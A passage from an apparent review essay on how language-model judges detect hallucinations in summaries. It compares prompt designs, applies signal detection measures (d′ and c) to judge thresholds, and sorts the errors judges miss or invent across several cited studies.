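Most of the small gain in recall came from GPT-4o, whose recall rose from 0.51 to 0.55 while its precision fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores didn't change. Gemini 1.5 Pro found no more of the true errors, but its false alarms rose by nearly half, apparently because the hint led it to report more errors overall.

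The hinted prompt also dropped the instruction to answer "None" if there were no errors, which may have made the model even more likely to report one. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which summaries have errors, so the hint would sometimes be false and the false alarms would probably be worse.

### One claim at a time

Another way to divide the task is to split the text into small claims and check each one separately. Peisakhovsky and colleagues adapted an existing method, FActScore, to do this. The judge breaks the summary into atomic facts, each stating one thing, and describes anything in each fact that the source doesn't support. It then merges duplicate descriptions. For example, if a summary credits the government with price measures that the central bank introduced, "the government made a presentation" and "the government introduced new measures" are both wrong for the same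 reason.

This method had an average F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for the step-by-step prompt. Peisakhovsky and colleagues conclude that letting a model reason freely works better than fixing its steps, though the individual scores support this less clearly than the averages do.

| Judge | Step-by-step prompt | Atomic facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.62 |
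| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Most of the gap comes from Gemini, whose recall fell to 0.30. Without Gemini, the averages would be 0.61 and 0.59. One of the two step-by-step prompts also told the judge to split the summary into statements, so the judge's reasoning wasn't always free-form.

Tamber and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing zero-shot judges on four sets of summaries, including FaithBench and RAGTruth. For the claim-by-claim version, Llama-3.3 70B first split every summary into claims. For the whole-summary version, they used two prompts, one from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average balanced accuracy in percent.

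| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary, FACTS prompt | Whole summary, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |

The four larger judges all did best when they judged whole summaries with the step-by-step or FACTS prompt. Llama-3.1 8B did far better judging claim by claim, and Qwen2.5 7B did about equally well either way. But the claim-by-claim judges used a different prompt, so the wording could account for some of the differences. The small judges also relied on a much larger model to split the text into claims.

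Detectors trained for the task, which need no prompt and so avoid the problem of wording, show a similar pattern. Four of the five detectors with fewer than 400 million parameters did better when checking individual claims than whole summaries. MiniCheck-RoBERTa-Large, for example, scored 68.8% on claims and 62.5% on whole summaries. The two larger detectors, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, did slightly better on whole summaries. Having less to check at once seems to help small models but to be unnecessary for larger ones.

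Checking claims separately can also lower the decision threshold for the whole text. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a fraction q of good claims, and a summary counts as hallucinated if any of its n claims fails. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of flagging a clean summary is:

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A judge that wrongly flags 3% of claims would flag 26% of clean summaries with ten claims each. The extra flags would hurt a judge that already flags too much, but they could help one that flags too little. Both Qwen models flagged too little on FaithBench, and both did better there when they judged claim by claim. Qwen2.5 72B reached 64.3% that way, compared with 55.2% and 58.3% on whole summaries.

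### Planning the check first

*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) divides the work by stage instead of by claim. The judge writes a plan for checking the text, carries it out step by step, and then answers yes or no. The prompt also includes a short task statement. For summaries, it describes the input as a document with its summary and the task as deciding whether the summary contains hallucinated content.

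Zhao and Zhang started by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo a bare question, then added the two parts one after the other. The table gives F1 and accuracy in percent.

| Task | Bare question | With task statement | With task statement and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 33.5 / 59.3 | 39.3 / 59.0 | 67.8 / 66.5 |
| Dialogue | 62.8 / 66.0 | 69.8 / 67.8 | 74.3 / 69.3 |
| Summaries | 24.7 / 55.8 | 60.0 / 65.3 | 65.9 / 69.2 |
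| Contradictions between two texts | 46.0 / 64.0 | 82.5 / 83.3 | 87.0 / 87.0 |
| Unanswerable maths problems | 50.9 / 59.5 | 50.3 / 59.5 | 80.3 / 81.5 |

HalluClean also beat a plain step-by-step prompt on all five tasks, with 69.2% accuracy on summaries compared with 54.3%. In FINAL, by contrast, a fixed procedure did slightly worse than a step-by-step prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo is much weaker than the judges in FINAL, so structure may again have helped the weaker model more. The plan doesn't account for all of the gain, though, since the task statement alone reached 65.3% on summaries.

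The stronger DeepSeek-V3 gained much less on the first three tasks. On answers to questions, the full procedure raised its F1 from 62.2 to 71.5 but its accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.5%. The total number of mistakes therefore stayed almost the same, with fewer missed hallucinations but more false alarms, so most of the F1 gain came from a lower threshold for flagging an answer. DeepSeek-V3 improved substantially at finding contradictions, from 67.3% to 80.3% accuracy, and unanswerable maths problems, from 68.0% to 89.5%.

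GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on those last two tasks suggest two different weaknesses. For contradictions, a two-sentence task statement raised accuracy by 19 points and the plan added only four more, so the judge had probably misread the task. For maths problems, the task statement made no difference and the plan added 22 points, so the weakness there seems to have been in the reasoning.

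## How can weak reasoning be told apart from misreading the task?

Comparing scores from different prompts can't show why a judge errs. Examples can help by clarifying the task, but also by supplying facts. Step-by-step reasoning can help by improving weak reasoning, but also by restating the labelling rule. Either can also make the judge flag more texts. Better evidence comes from changing the rule to see whether the verdicts change to match, and from checking the judge's reasons. Researchers have run most of these tests only on models from 2024 or earlier.

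### Four prompts and a tempting conclusion

The fullest comparison of prompts is a two-by-two design, with or without examples and with or without reasoning. Here are invented balanced accuracies, in percent, for three judges.

| Judge | Neither | Examples only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | 61 | 76 |
| B | 60 | 61 | 75 | 76 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 63 | 78 |

Examples add 15 points to Judge A's score whether or not it reasons, and reasoning adds only one. A may always have been able to compare the texts but lacked the right rule for what to flag. Judge B shows the opposite pattern, so it seems to have had the right rule but reasoned badly. Judge C gains little from either addition alone, but examples add 15 points once it also reasons, so it seems to have both problems. Without the last column, neither addition would appear to help C much.

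All three conclusions could be wrong. A might have understood the rule from the start, and its examples might have helped by revealing facts about the test item, as FaithJudge's could, or by including worked reasoning that taught A how to compare two texts. B might have misread the task, even if writing out its steps fixed the mistake. Suppose B wrongly flagged the pool summary for leaving out the café. When it writes out its steps, it might begin by repeating its instructions, notice that they exclude omissions, and drop the complaint.

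GPT-3.5 seems to have misread a task in a way that could be mistaken for weak reasoning. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked it to rate summaries on four separate qualities, including fluency and consistency with the source. Its written analyses showed that it let other qualities affect its rating of the one it was asked about. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with human ratings when it gave only a score, and 0.52 when it wrote an analysis first. Adding examples to the analysis prompt lowered the correlation, to 0.37 with one example and 0.49 with five. Someone who saw only these correlations could conclude that GPT-3.5 understood the task but reasoned badly, because writing an analysis helped and adding examples didn't.

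A few extra prompts would make the two-by-two design more informative. To test whether examples teach the rule, a researcher can take them from other articles, leave out worked reasoning, and check whether shuffling their labels removes the gain. To test whether reasoning itself helps, the researcher can repeat the rule just before the verdict without asking for reasoning. If this produces the same gain as asking for reasoning, the improvement probably came from the reminder of the rule.

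### More flags, same judgment

A new prompt can also raise a score by moving the judge's decision threshold. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of human perception, separates the threshold from the ability to tell two kinds of item apart. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use its usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate, the share of hallucinated texts that the judge flags. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean texts that it flags. The function z (the inverse normal function) turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling hallucinated texts from clean ones. A positive c means it is biased against flagging, and a negative c means it is biased toward flagging.

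The table applies the formulas to an invented judge with three prompts.

| Prompt | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| New prompt, lower threshold | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.735 | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| New prompt, better judgment | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.795 | 1.78 | 0.39 |

In the second row, balanced accuracy rises by 3.5 points and, if half the texts are hallucinated, F1 rises from 0.63 to 0.72. But d′ stays almost the same because the judge only flags more texts of both kinds, hallucinated or not. A researcher looking at accuracy and F1 could easily report this as a better judge. In the third row, the judge catches as many hallucinations as in the second with no more false alarms than in the first, and d′ rises to 1.78.

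In practice, a judge's discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) often both change. Giving o3-mini nine annotated summaries on FaithBench raised its d′ from about 1.4 to 2.0 and lowered its c from about 0.85 to 0.11. Judges with equal scores can also have thresholds biased in opposite directions. Perplexity Decider and gpt-6-sol tied on RAGTruth, but their c values were 0.69 and −0.50, respectively.

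Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found a real case that resembles the second row, although their models became more lenient instead of stricter. Three models checked solutions to maths problems. In some runs, the conversation already contained a different solution that the model had checked and, if necessary, repaired. This resembles a prompt with one worked example, except that the model had supplied the verdict itself. The researchers tested each model with five wordings of the instructions. In all 15 combinations, the earlier episode made the model less inclined to flag errors, and balanced accuracy rose. The change in d′ was not statistically significant in any combination.

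d′ may still have changed. It rose slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations, and its margin of error was twice that of c, so only a fairly big change would have shown up.

### What d′ can and can't show

In theory, d′ stays constant when only the threshold, c, moves. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests this on models that had to say whether an AI had written a text. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. On average, changing the percentage moved c by 1.19 and d′ by 0.14. In a third of the comparisons, neither measure was very informative because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. The results fit the theory fairly well, but a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ is weak evidence that a judge has improved, since a shift in the threshold could also produce it.

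The formulas also assume that the evidence of error varies equally among hallucinated and clean texts. It may vary more among hallucinated texts, since some hallucinations are glaring and others subtle. Suppose the evidence averages 0 in clean texts, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1.5 in hallucinated texts, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Lowering the threshold from 1.28 to 0.5 would then reduce d′ from 1.43 to 1.17, although the judge is no worse than before. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version of d′ that allows for unequal variation but requires confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

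Researchers can also compare hallucination judges by AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), each judge outputs one token, and its score for a text is the probability it assigns to the answer "hallucinated". This method only works if the researcher can see the probabilities, and these judges had their thinking turned off.

A rate of 0 or 1 makes z infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the formulas to refusals of unsafe requests, avoids this with a standard small correction.

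A judge may also be biased toward one answer, whatever the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues asked models whether using a certain tool in a certain situation was wise, and then whether it was a mistake. A model that is cautious about tools should say "no" more often to the first question and "yes" more often to the second, while a model biased toward "no" will say it more often to both. This bias explained most of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models. To run the same check for hallucinations, one can ask both "Is this summary hallucinated?" and "Is this summary faithful?"

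In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models on ReaLMistake, a set of 900 expert-labeled responses. Listing the option "error" before "no error" raised average recall by 16 points with one wording of the question and 27 with another, although the effect varied greatly between models and tasks.

### Changing the rule

Changing the labelling rule can shift c, just as changing the threshold can. Valjakka and colleagues show this with 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each paired with a short reference answer. One prompt told the judge to flag anything the reference didn't support. Another told it to flag only contradictions and false details, so true additions were acceptable. The human labels followed the lenient rule. The table shows results for four of the seven judges, calculated from the published error counts, with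 the strict rule first.

| Judge | Hallucinated answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% → 88% | 76% → 15% | 1.6 → 2.2 | −1.5 → −0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% → 84% | 51% → 12% | 1.8 → 2.2 | −0.9 → 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% → 86% | 17% → 11% | 2.2 → 2.3 | −0.1 → 0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% → 35% | 43% → 5% | 0.8 → 1.2 | −0.2 → 1.0 |

GPT-5.4 was doing what the strict prompt asked, but the human labels followed a different rule. Someone who saw only the numbers could therefore think the model had been far too quick to flag.

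The texts a judge flags can show whether it is applying a strict rule or a low threshold. A low threshold should produce false alarms of every kind, while a strict rule should produce them mainly on answers with true additions. Valjakka and colleagues removed the additions from a set of answers and ran the strict prompt again. The false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the additions had caused more than half of the false alarms.

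They also ran their own two-by-two test on GPT-5-mini, crossing the two rules with a short prompt and a more structured one. The lenient rule improved agreement with the human labels in both formats, and the extra structure made no detectable difference. This design is more convincing than one that crosses examples with reasoning, because it changes the suspected cause directly.

Claude Opus 4.7's result is puzzling because it flagged only 17% of the clean answers under the strict rule, so it must have let many true additions pass. That would be a serious fault in source-grounded detection. The cause could be a failure to understand the task, knowledge interference, or a reasonable reading of a prompt that Valjakka and colleagues themselves call ambiguous. To tell these explanations apart, they would need human labels that follow the strict rule, which they leave to future work.

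The researchers first checked whether the seven judges could follow the lenient rule in six simple cases. All of them passed, including Llama-3-8B, which then missed 65% of the hallucinated answers in the main test. A judge can evidently follow a rule in easy cases and still fail to apply it to real texts.

### Elephants and swapped labels

Political scientists have a similar problem when they use models to label news reports, because their categories don't always match everyday meanings. In a codebook (a set of labelling rules) on violence in Pakistan, a clash between a crowd and the police normally counts as a "violent political demonstration", not a "riot". Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, devised tests of whether a model follows such definitions or relies on the category names. They ran several of the tests on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, but ran the last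 three in the table only on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Name the category that matches a definition or example copied from the codebook | Three of the four models did well |
| Order | Give the same labels when the categories appear in a different order | All four models changed some labels |
| Exclusion | Reject a category if the report mentions an elephant, but only when the codebook contains that rule | Both models did poorly |
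| Meaningless labels | Use names such as "LABEL_1" in place of the real ones | Both models did worse than with the real names |
| Swapped labels | Follow the definitions after the category names trade places | Both models did worse than with the real names |

The models could find a definition in the prompt, but they relied heavily on the category's name when labelling a report. In one comparison of shortened codebooks, Mistral-7B did better with the names alone than with names and definitions.

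These tests are easy to adapt. To test recall, a researcher can ask the judge whether a true but unsupported addition counts as an error. For the exclusion test, the researcher could add "ignore any errors in prices" to the prompt for the pool summary. A judge that follows its instructions should then list the Vermeer phrase but not the €500,000. Replacing "hallucinated" with "type A" would show how far the judge relies on its own idea of a hallucination.

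Failing one of these tests doesn't always mean that the judge misread the rule. To pass the exclusion test, a model had to answer correctly for all four combinations of original or altered report and original or altered codebook. Mistral-7B's F1 on this codebook was only 0.53, so it would have mislabeled many reports even without the alterations. Swapped labels are also unnatural, and a model that struggles to call a riot an "assassination" may still follow definitions well when the names make sense.

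Nobody seems to have repeated the whole set on current models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the nearest recent test and covers ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked each model to produce something that fits a concept, then asked the same model whether it fits. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for a single valid example but 0.60 for a list of examples. Recent models therefore don't always apply a concept consistently.

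A hallucination judge could write a summary with one true but unsupported addition, then judge that summary. This check needs no human labels, but a judge that consistently applies the wrong rule would pass it. In a medical test, the more consistent models were more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified.

### Changing one quality at a time

A judge that understands which quality to rate shouldn't change its score when some other quality changes. Hu and colleagues designed 18 alterations on this principle and applied each to 1,000 texts. The table shows how much four of them lowered GPT-3.5's average scores on a five-point scale. "Non-hallucination" here covers only unsupported additions, and "non-contradiction" covers conflicts with the source.

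| Alteration | Grammar | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.41 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| Facts changed to contradict the source | 2.78 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Contradicting the source lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points, although its grammar was as good as before. Adding unsupported details had a more specific effect. Deleting a sentence barely changed the scores for non-hallucination and informativeness, so GPT-3.5 may have given a stable non-hallucination score because it did not respond to the deletion, rather than because it was distinguishing omissions from hallucinations.

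GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right score and worse at leaving the others alone. A stronger model was not less confused.

Hu and colleagues tried definitions at five levels of detail, and GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same scores with all of them, so it seems to have relied on the name of each quality rather than its definition. Detailed definitions did help with unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination". Telling the model to consider only the quality in question brought small, unreliable improvements.

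The test can't always distinguish a judge that misunderstands a rule from one that understands it but doesn't follow it. A judge may know what grammar is and still mark down a text's grammar because the text made a bad impression. The alterations, which GPT-4 wrote, were also imperfect. For example, an added detail makes a text less simple as well as less faithful. However, human annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed about which qualities each alteration should affect, with a 94.4% match when they had detailed definitions.

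A simple test for a yes-or-no hallucination judge is to add spelling mistakes to summaries that contain no hallucinations. If the judge starts flagging these summaries, it is applying a broader rule than the one in its prompt.

### Looking for only one kind of error

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether a judge can stick to a narrow rule. They took 125 one-sentence summaries of news articles, each with a planted error of one of five types: a wrong date, name, number or pronoun, or an inserted or removed "not". Each type appeared in 25 summaries. They told the judge to look for one type and ignore the rest.

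A judge that ignored this instruction and flagged every error would have 100% recall and 20% precision, and GPT-4 came close to that. The counts below follow from its published precision and recall, with zero-shot prompts first and few-shot second.

| Type to look for | Flagged among the 25 errors of that type | Flagged among the 100 other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 22 → 23 | 49 → 64 |
| Names | 24 → 24 | 93 → 95 |
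| "Not" | 24 → 24 | 85 → 83 |
| Numbers | 25 → 25 | 78 → 89 |
| Pronouns | 24 → 24 | 97 → 93 |

None of the 16 models could do the task. GPT-4 had no trouble noticing the errors, so weak comparison of the two texts can't explain its result. It failed to apply the limit in its instructions. With examples of the right error type, the number of errors it wrongly flagged rose from 402 of 500 to 424. A model can therefore still misread the task when given examples, which is another reason not to conclude from a two-by-two design that it understood the task.

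Some models may have understood the instruction but been unable to sort errors into types, since a wrong date, for example, is often also a wrong number. Models may also be strongly inclined to report any error they find, since that is usually what people want. With only 25 errors of each type, small differences mean little. The main limitation is that these models date from 2023, and no published study seems to have repeated the test on current ones. The test would be easy to repeat, and its instruction resembles those in source-grounded prompts, which often tell a judge to report unsupported content and ignore omissions.

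### Checking the judge's reasons

A judge can also give the right label for the wrong reason, as did the judge that flagged only the missing café. Reading its explanation would reveal the mistake.

Laban and colleagues had annotators check more than 3,600 explanations from 16 models, each for a summary that contained a known error and that the model had flagged. Nine of the models gave a fully correct explanation less than 10% of the time, and only Bard, Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 did so more than half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 5 to 10 points more accurate than Claude 1.3 but gave only about half as many correct explanations. A model can therefore score well while flagging summaries for the wrong reasons.

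Kamoi and colleagues found the same problem in early 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus mostly explained their verdicts fairly well, but three open models often gave faulty reasoning even when the verdict was correct. The check was small, with 20 cases from each of the three tasks.

Newer models do much better, at least on easy errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke the user's requirements. The models caught nearly all the bad recommendations, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement that was broken. However, the models always had the evidence they needed, and each bad recommendation broke only one requirement.

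Sorting a judge's mistakes by cause helps to diagnose it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri did this for 50 false alarms by Ministral-3-14B, the model that raised the most in their study. In 41 of them, the model was wrong. Eight were defensible under a stricter standard than the task called for, which suggests the model was applying a different rule. In the remaining one, the human label was probably wrong. A single author sorted them, so the split is only a rough guide.

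The reason a model gives for an answer may not be the real one. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested this on simple puzzles, such as finding which person in an invented list spends time with a student. They checked whether each explanation was factual (it agreed with the text) and consistent (it led to the answer given). These are the results for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

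| Order | Correct answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| Answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |

When the model answered first, its explanation nearly always fitted the answer, but about half of the explanations were factually wrong. It seems to have been justifying an answer it had already given. When it explained first, more than a third of its answers didn't follow from the explanation. The later text-davinci-002 did much better when it explained first, with 91.6% of its explanations factual and 85.2% consistent with its answers.

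This matters when users can't see a reasoning model's raw reasoning, because the explanation in its answer may read well without describing how the model reached its verdict.

The best safeguard is to test the judge's stated reason as a hypothesis. Chen and colleagues found that in about 60% of the false alarms, the stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. In other runs, they put the restaurant's name on each review. That reason no longer appeared and false alarms fell sharply, so the missing names had been a cause. Some judges still rejected many good recommendations, so it was not the only cause.

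### Which test to run first

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest tests, and to check that a judge has the right rule before studying how it reasons.

1. **Calculate d′ and c for the existing results.** If a new prompt has changed only c, the remaining question is why the judge flags more or less than before. Asking the question in reverse will show whether it simply prefers one answer.
2. **Try the rule on tiny cases.** Each should need almost no reasoning and test one part of the rule, such as an omission, a loose paraphrase or a true addition.
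3. **Change one part of the rule on real texts.** The prompt might allow true additions, or tell the judge to ignore prices. The verdicts that depend on that part should change, and the others should stay the same.
4. **Read the explanations.** These should include some for correct verdicts, since a judge can be right for the wrong reason.
5. **Remove the suspected cause and test again.** If the judge seems to lose track of the rule, repeat it just before the verdict. If it seems to compare badly, give it the one sentence of the source that matters.

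| Pattern of results | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| c changes, d′ doesn't, and the judge follows changes to the rule | A different decision threshold |
| The judge fails the tiny cases, or its verdicts ignore changes to the rule | Task-comprehension failure |
| It passes the tiny cases but objects to omissions or style in real texts | Task-comprehension failure that appears only in longer or harder texts |
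| It follows changes to the rule, but its explanations misquote the source or draw bad inferences, and supplying the right sentence helps | Reasoning failure |
| It catches false additions but accepts true ones that the source doesn't support | Knowledge interference, or a rule that allows true additions |

If the judge still accepts the true additions when the prompt explicitly forbids them, and the tiny cases show that it has understood the rule, knowledge interference is the better explanation. Peisakhovsky and colleagues looked for this interference in FINAL by replacing true additions with false ones.

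## What kinds of error do model judges make?

In FINAL, the benchmark of listed errors in news summaries, the errors that judges missed most often were additions that were true but absent from the source. Their false alarms most often came from failing to make a simple inference or from flagging omissions. These mistakes probably have different causes, so one change to the prompt is unlikely to fix them all.

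### Errors that the judges missed

Peisakhovsky and colleagues randomly sampled 150 missed errors from each of their four judges and sorted them by hand into four kinds. They first confirmed that the judge had missed each one, in case GPT-4o had matched the two lists of errors wrongly. They illustrate the four kinds with summaries of a short article about the Hayabusa2 spacecraft. The article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid in a groundbreaking mission, collected samples and later returned them to Earth.

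| Kind of missed error | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic correct | Adds something true that the source doesn't contain | Names the asteroid as Ryugu, which is right |
| Extrinsic wrong | Adds something false that the source doesn't contain | Names the asteroid as Bennu |
| Intrinsic alteration | Changes something in the source | Says the spacecraft "will return" the samples |
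| Intrinsic composition | Combines correct facts wrongly | Calls the research groundbreaking, when the article says this of the mission |

True additions were the most common kind of miss for every judge. They made up 102 of GPT-4o's 150 misses. Another 17 were false additions, and the remaining 31 misrepresented something in the source.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the mix of misses but not the miss rate for each kind of error, so these counts alone don't show that GPT-4o is especially bad at spotting true additions. If two-thirds of all the errors in FINAL were true additions, a judge that missed errors at random would produce the same split. True additions are common in the benchmark. Even with the prompt that found the most errors, GPT-4o missed 44% of the errors, so the true additions it missed would alone make up about 30% of the total.

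### Did GPT-4o miss them because it knew they were true?

Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o accepted these additions because they matched information it had learned in training. They tested this in two ways, using only GPT-4o.

To test whether GPT-4o could recognise the added facts as true, the researchers asked people to write a question for each addition, using only the source. In their example, an article describes Neil Armstrong's walk on the Moon without giving the date, and the summary adds 20 July 1969. The question is when Armstrong first walked on the Moon, and the proposed answer is that date. GPT-4o then classified the answer as "correct" or "incorrect", and the probability it gave to "correct" is called P(True). Models are sometimes biased towards the first option, so the researchers ran each question ten times in each order and averaged the results. Most scores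 for the true additions were close to 1, so GPT-4o could recognise most of these facts as true.

That doesn't show that GPT-4o missed these additions because it knew them, since the researchers calculated P(True) only for the ones it missed. It may have known the ones it flagged just as well, because news summaries tend to add familiar things such as cities and first names. In that case, knowledge wouldn't explain why it missed some true additions and caught others.

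The other test is stronger because it changes the suspected cause. People replaced each true addition with something similar but false. For example, if a summary correctly placed protests in London but the article didn't name the city, they might substitute another British city. The source supports neither version, so a judge that checks only the source should treat them alike. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false versions, although it had missed all of the true ones.

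This probably overstates the effect. The test included only errors that GPT-4o had missed once, and because a model's answers vary from run to run, a second attempt at the unchanged summaries would have caught some of them by chance. Peisakhovsky and colleagues don't report such a run. If it had caught 30%, making the additions false would have raised detection by 58 points instead of 88. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the second attempt would have had to catch nearly nine in ten of the errors that the first had missed.

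A false replacement can also be easier to catch because it contradicts the article, regardless of what the model knows. Suppose the article about the protests quotes the Metropolitan Police, London's police force. Replacing "London" with "Manchester" then turns a detail that merely goes beyond the article into one that conflicts with it. Some of the replacements may have had this effect. Choosing false details that nothing in the article bears on would avoid it.

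### Interference or a misread rule?

Despite these reservations, the replacement test is good evidence that GPT-4o's verdicts depended on whether an addition was true. This suggests knowledge interference, but a judge that had misread its task as finding false statements would also pass "London" and flag "Manchester".

The prompts leave some room for such a misreading. They define an error as information the text can't verify, but none of the published versions includes the words "even if it is true". A judge could also take a middle position and treat common knowledge as fair background for reading the article. For example, someone who knows London will read "Forest Gate" and think of east London without feeling they have added anything.

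One could separate these explanations by asking the judge directly about each addition it missed, for example "Does the article say which city the protests were in?" If it answers no, it can detect that the information is missing, and it passed the summary because it was applying some other rule. If it answers "Yes, London", its knowledge has distorted its reading of the article. Peisakhovsky and colleagues don't report a test like this, so their result shows that knowledge affects the verdict but doesn't show at which step.

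Either way, GPT-4o is least reliable on the errors that readers are also least likely to notice, because nothing about them looks wrong. Missing them may be harmless in a news summary, but it is more serious when a company's chatbot has to answer only from the company's manual, since a statement that is true of most products may not be true of that company's.

### Errors that the judges imagined

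Peisakhovsky and colleagues also sorted 100 false alarms from each judge, again by hand. The examples concern an accurate summary of the Hayabusa2 article.

| Kind of false alarm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked information | The source states the fact outright, and the judge doesn't see it | The judge says the article never mentions the return of the samples |
| Missed deduction | The fact follows from the source, and the judge doesn't infer it | The judge says the article doesn't show that Hayabusa2 is Japanese |
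| Omission | The judge objects to something the summary leaves out | The summary doesn't call the mission a major achievement |
| Overly literal | The judge objects to a harmless change of wording | The summary says "spacecraft" where the article says "probe" |
| Invented | The judge objects to something that neither text contains | The judge takes "has returned" to mean that the landing was recent |

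The most common errors were missed deductions and omissions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues expected the missed deductions, because inferring a fact is harder than looking it up. The omissions surprised them, and they took them as a sign that the judges followed instructions poorly.

The judge's doubt that Hayabusa2 is Japanese is a reasoning failure, because the judge checks the right thing but doesn't connect the article's first two sentences. The complaint about the missing achievement is a task-comprehension failure, like the complaint about the café in the pool example.

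Some missed deductions may come from a misread rule. A judge that required every detail to be stated explicitly would also reject "Japan's Hayabusa2", along with most other valid inferences. Here, the judge's explanation suggests a failed inference rather than a strict standard. It describes an unnamed Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid and adds that the article "later discusses the Hayabusa2 landing", as if there were two landings.

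Peisakhovsky and colleagues don't say which prompt produced the false alarms they sorted, and the step-by-step prompts don't explicitly exclude omissions. If the judges complained about omissions under one of those prompts, they broke a rule that was only implied. This would still be a comprehension failure, but one extra sentence in the prompt might reduce it.

### Errors that clearer guidelines might fix

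In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked which mistakes a judge could avoid with better instructions. Their six models marked errors in translations and propaganda techniques in news articles. They also checked weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from structured data. In these, they looked for statements that contradicted the data, couldn't be checked against it, or were misleading, incoherent or repetitive.

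The researchers then checked 216 of the annotations by hand without knowing which model had made them. They left out the translations because they didn't know most of the languages well enough. They judged 49.5% of the annotations fully correct and another 9.2% partly correct. For the three reasoning models, 56.4% were fully correct, which implies about 43% for the other three models. They judged 50.5% of the explanations correct overall, and 58.3% of those from the reasoning models.

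These figures are a poor guide to how often a hallucination judge is right. Half of the annotations concern propaganda, where there is no source to check. The researchers also took the same number of annotations from every category within each task, so rare and difficult categories count as much as common ones. The task is hard for people too, since human annotators did no better when the researchers checked a sample of their work the same way.

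Models often found a real problem but gave it the wrong label, such as "incoherent" for a statement that contradicted the data. They also flagged things that weren't problems, such as rounded numbers and stray formatting. Kasner and colleagues think more descriptive guidelines or additional examples could fix these mistakes, which implies that the models lacked the right rule. They saw a deeper problem, which a clearer rule wouldn't fix, when a model misread the data, for instance by saying that there were no wind speed measurements when there were.

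The explanations revealed other faults. Some objected to facts that were "missing" from the text, much like the complaints about omissions in FINAL. Some treated a subjective phrase, such as "long-lasting usage" in a phone description, as a factual error. In a few cases, mostly from GPT-4o, the model marked a span as an error and then explained that it was correct, as when it marked the reported length of a football match but wrote that it "aligns with the data".

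Kasner and colleagues didn't correct the guidelines and recount the mistakes, but an earlier test on 84 of the data-based texts gives some idea of what would happen. The base prompt contained the guidelines written for human annotators and asked for a reason for each span. Each of the other prompts differed from it in one way.

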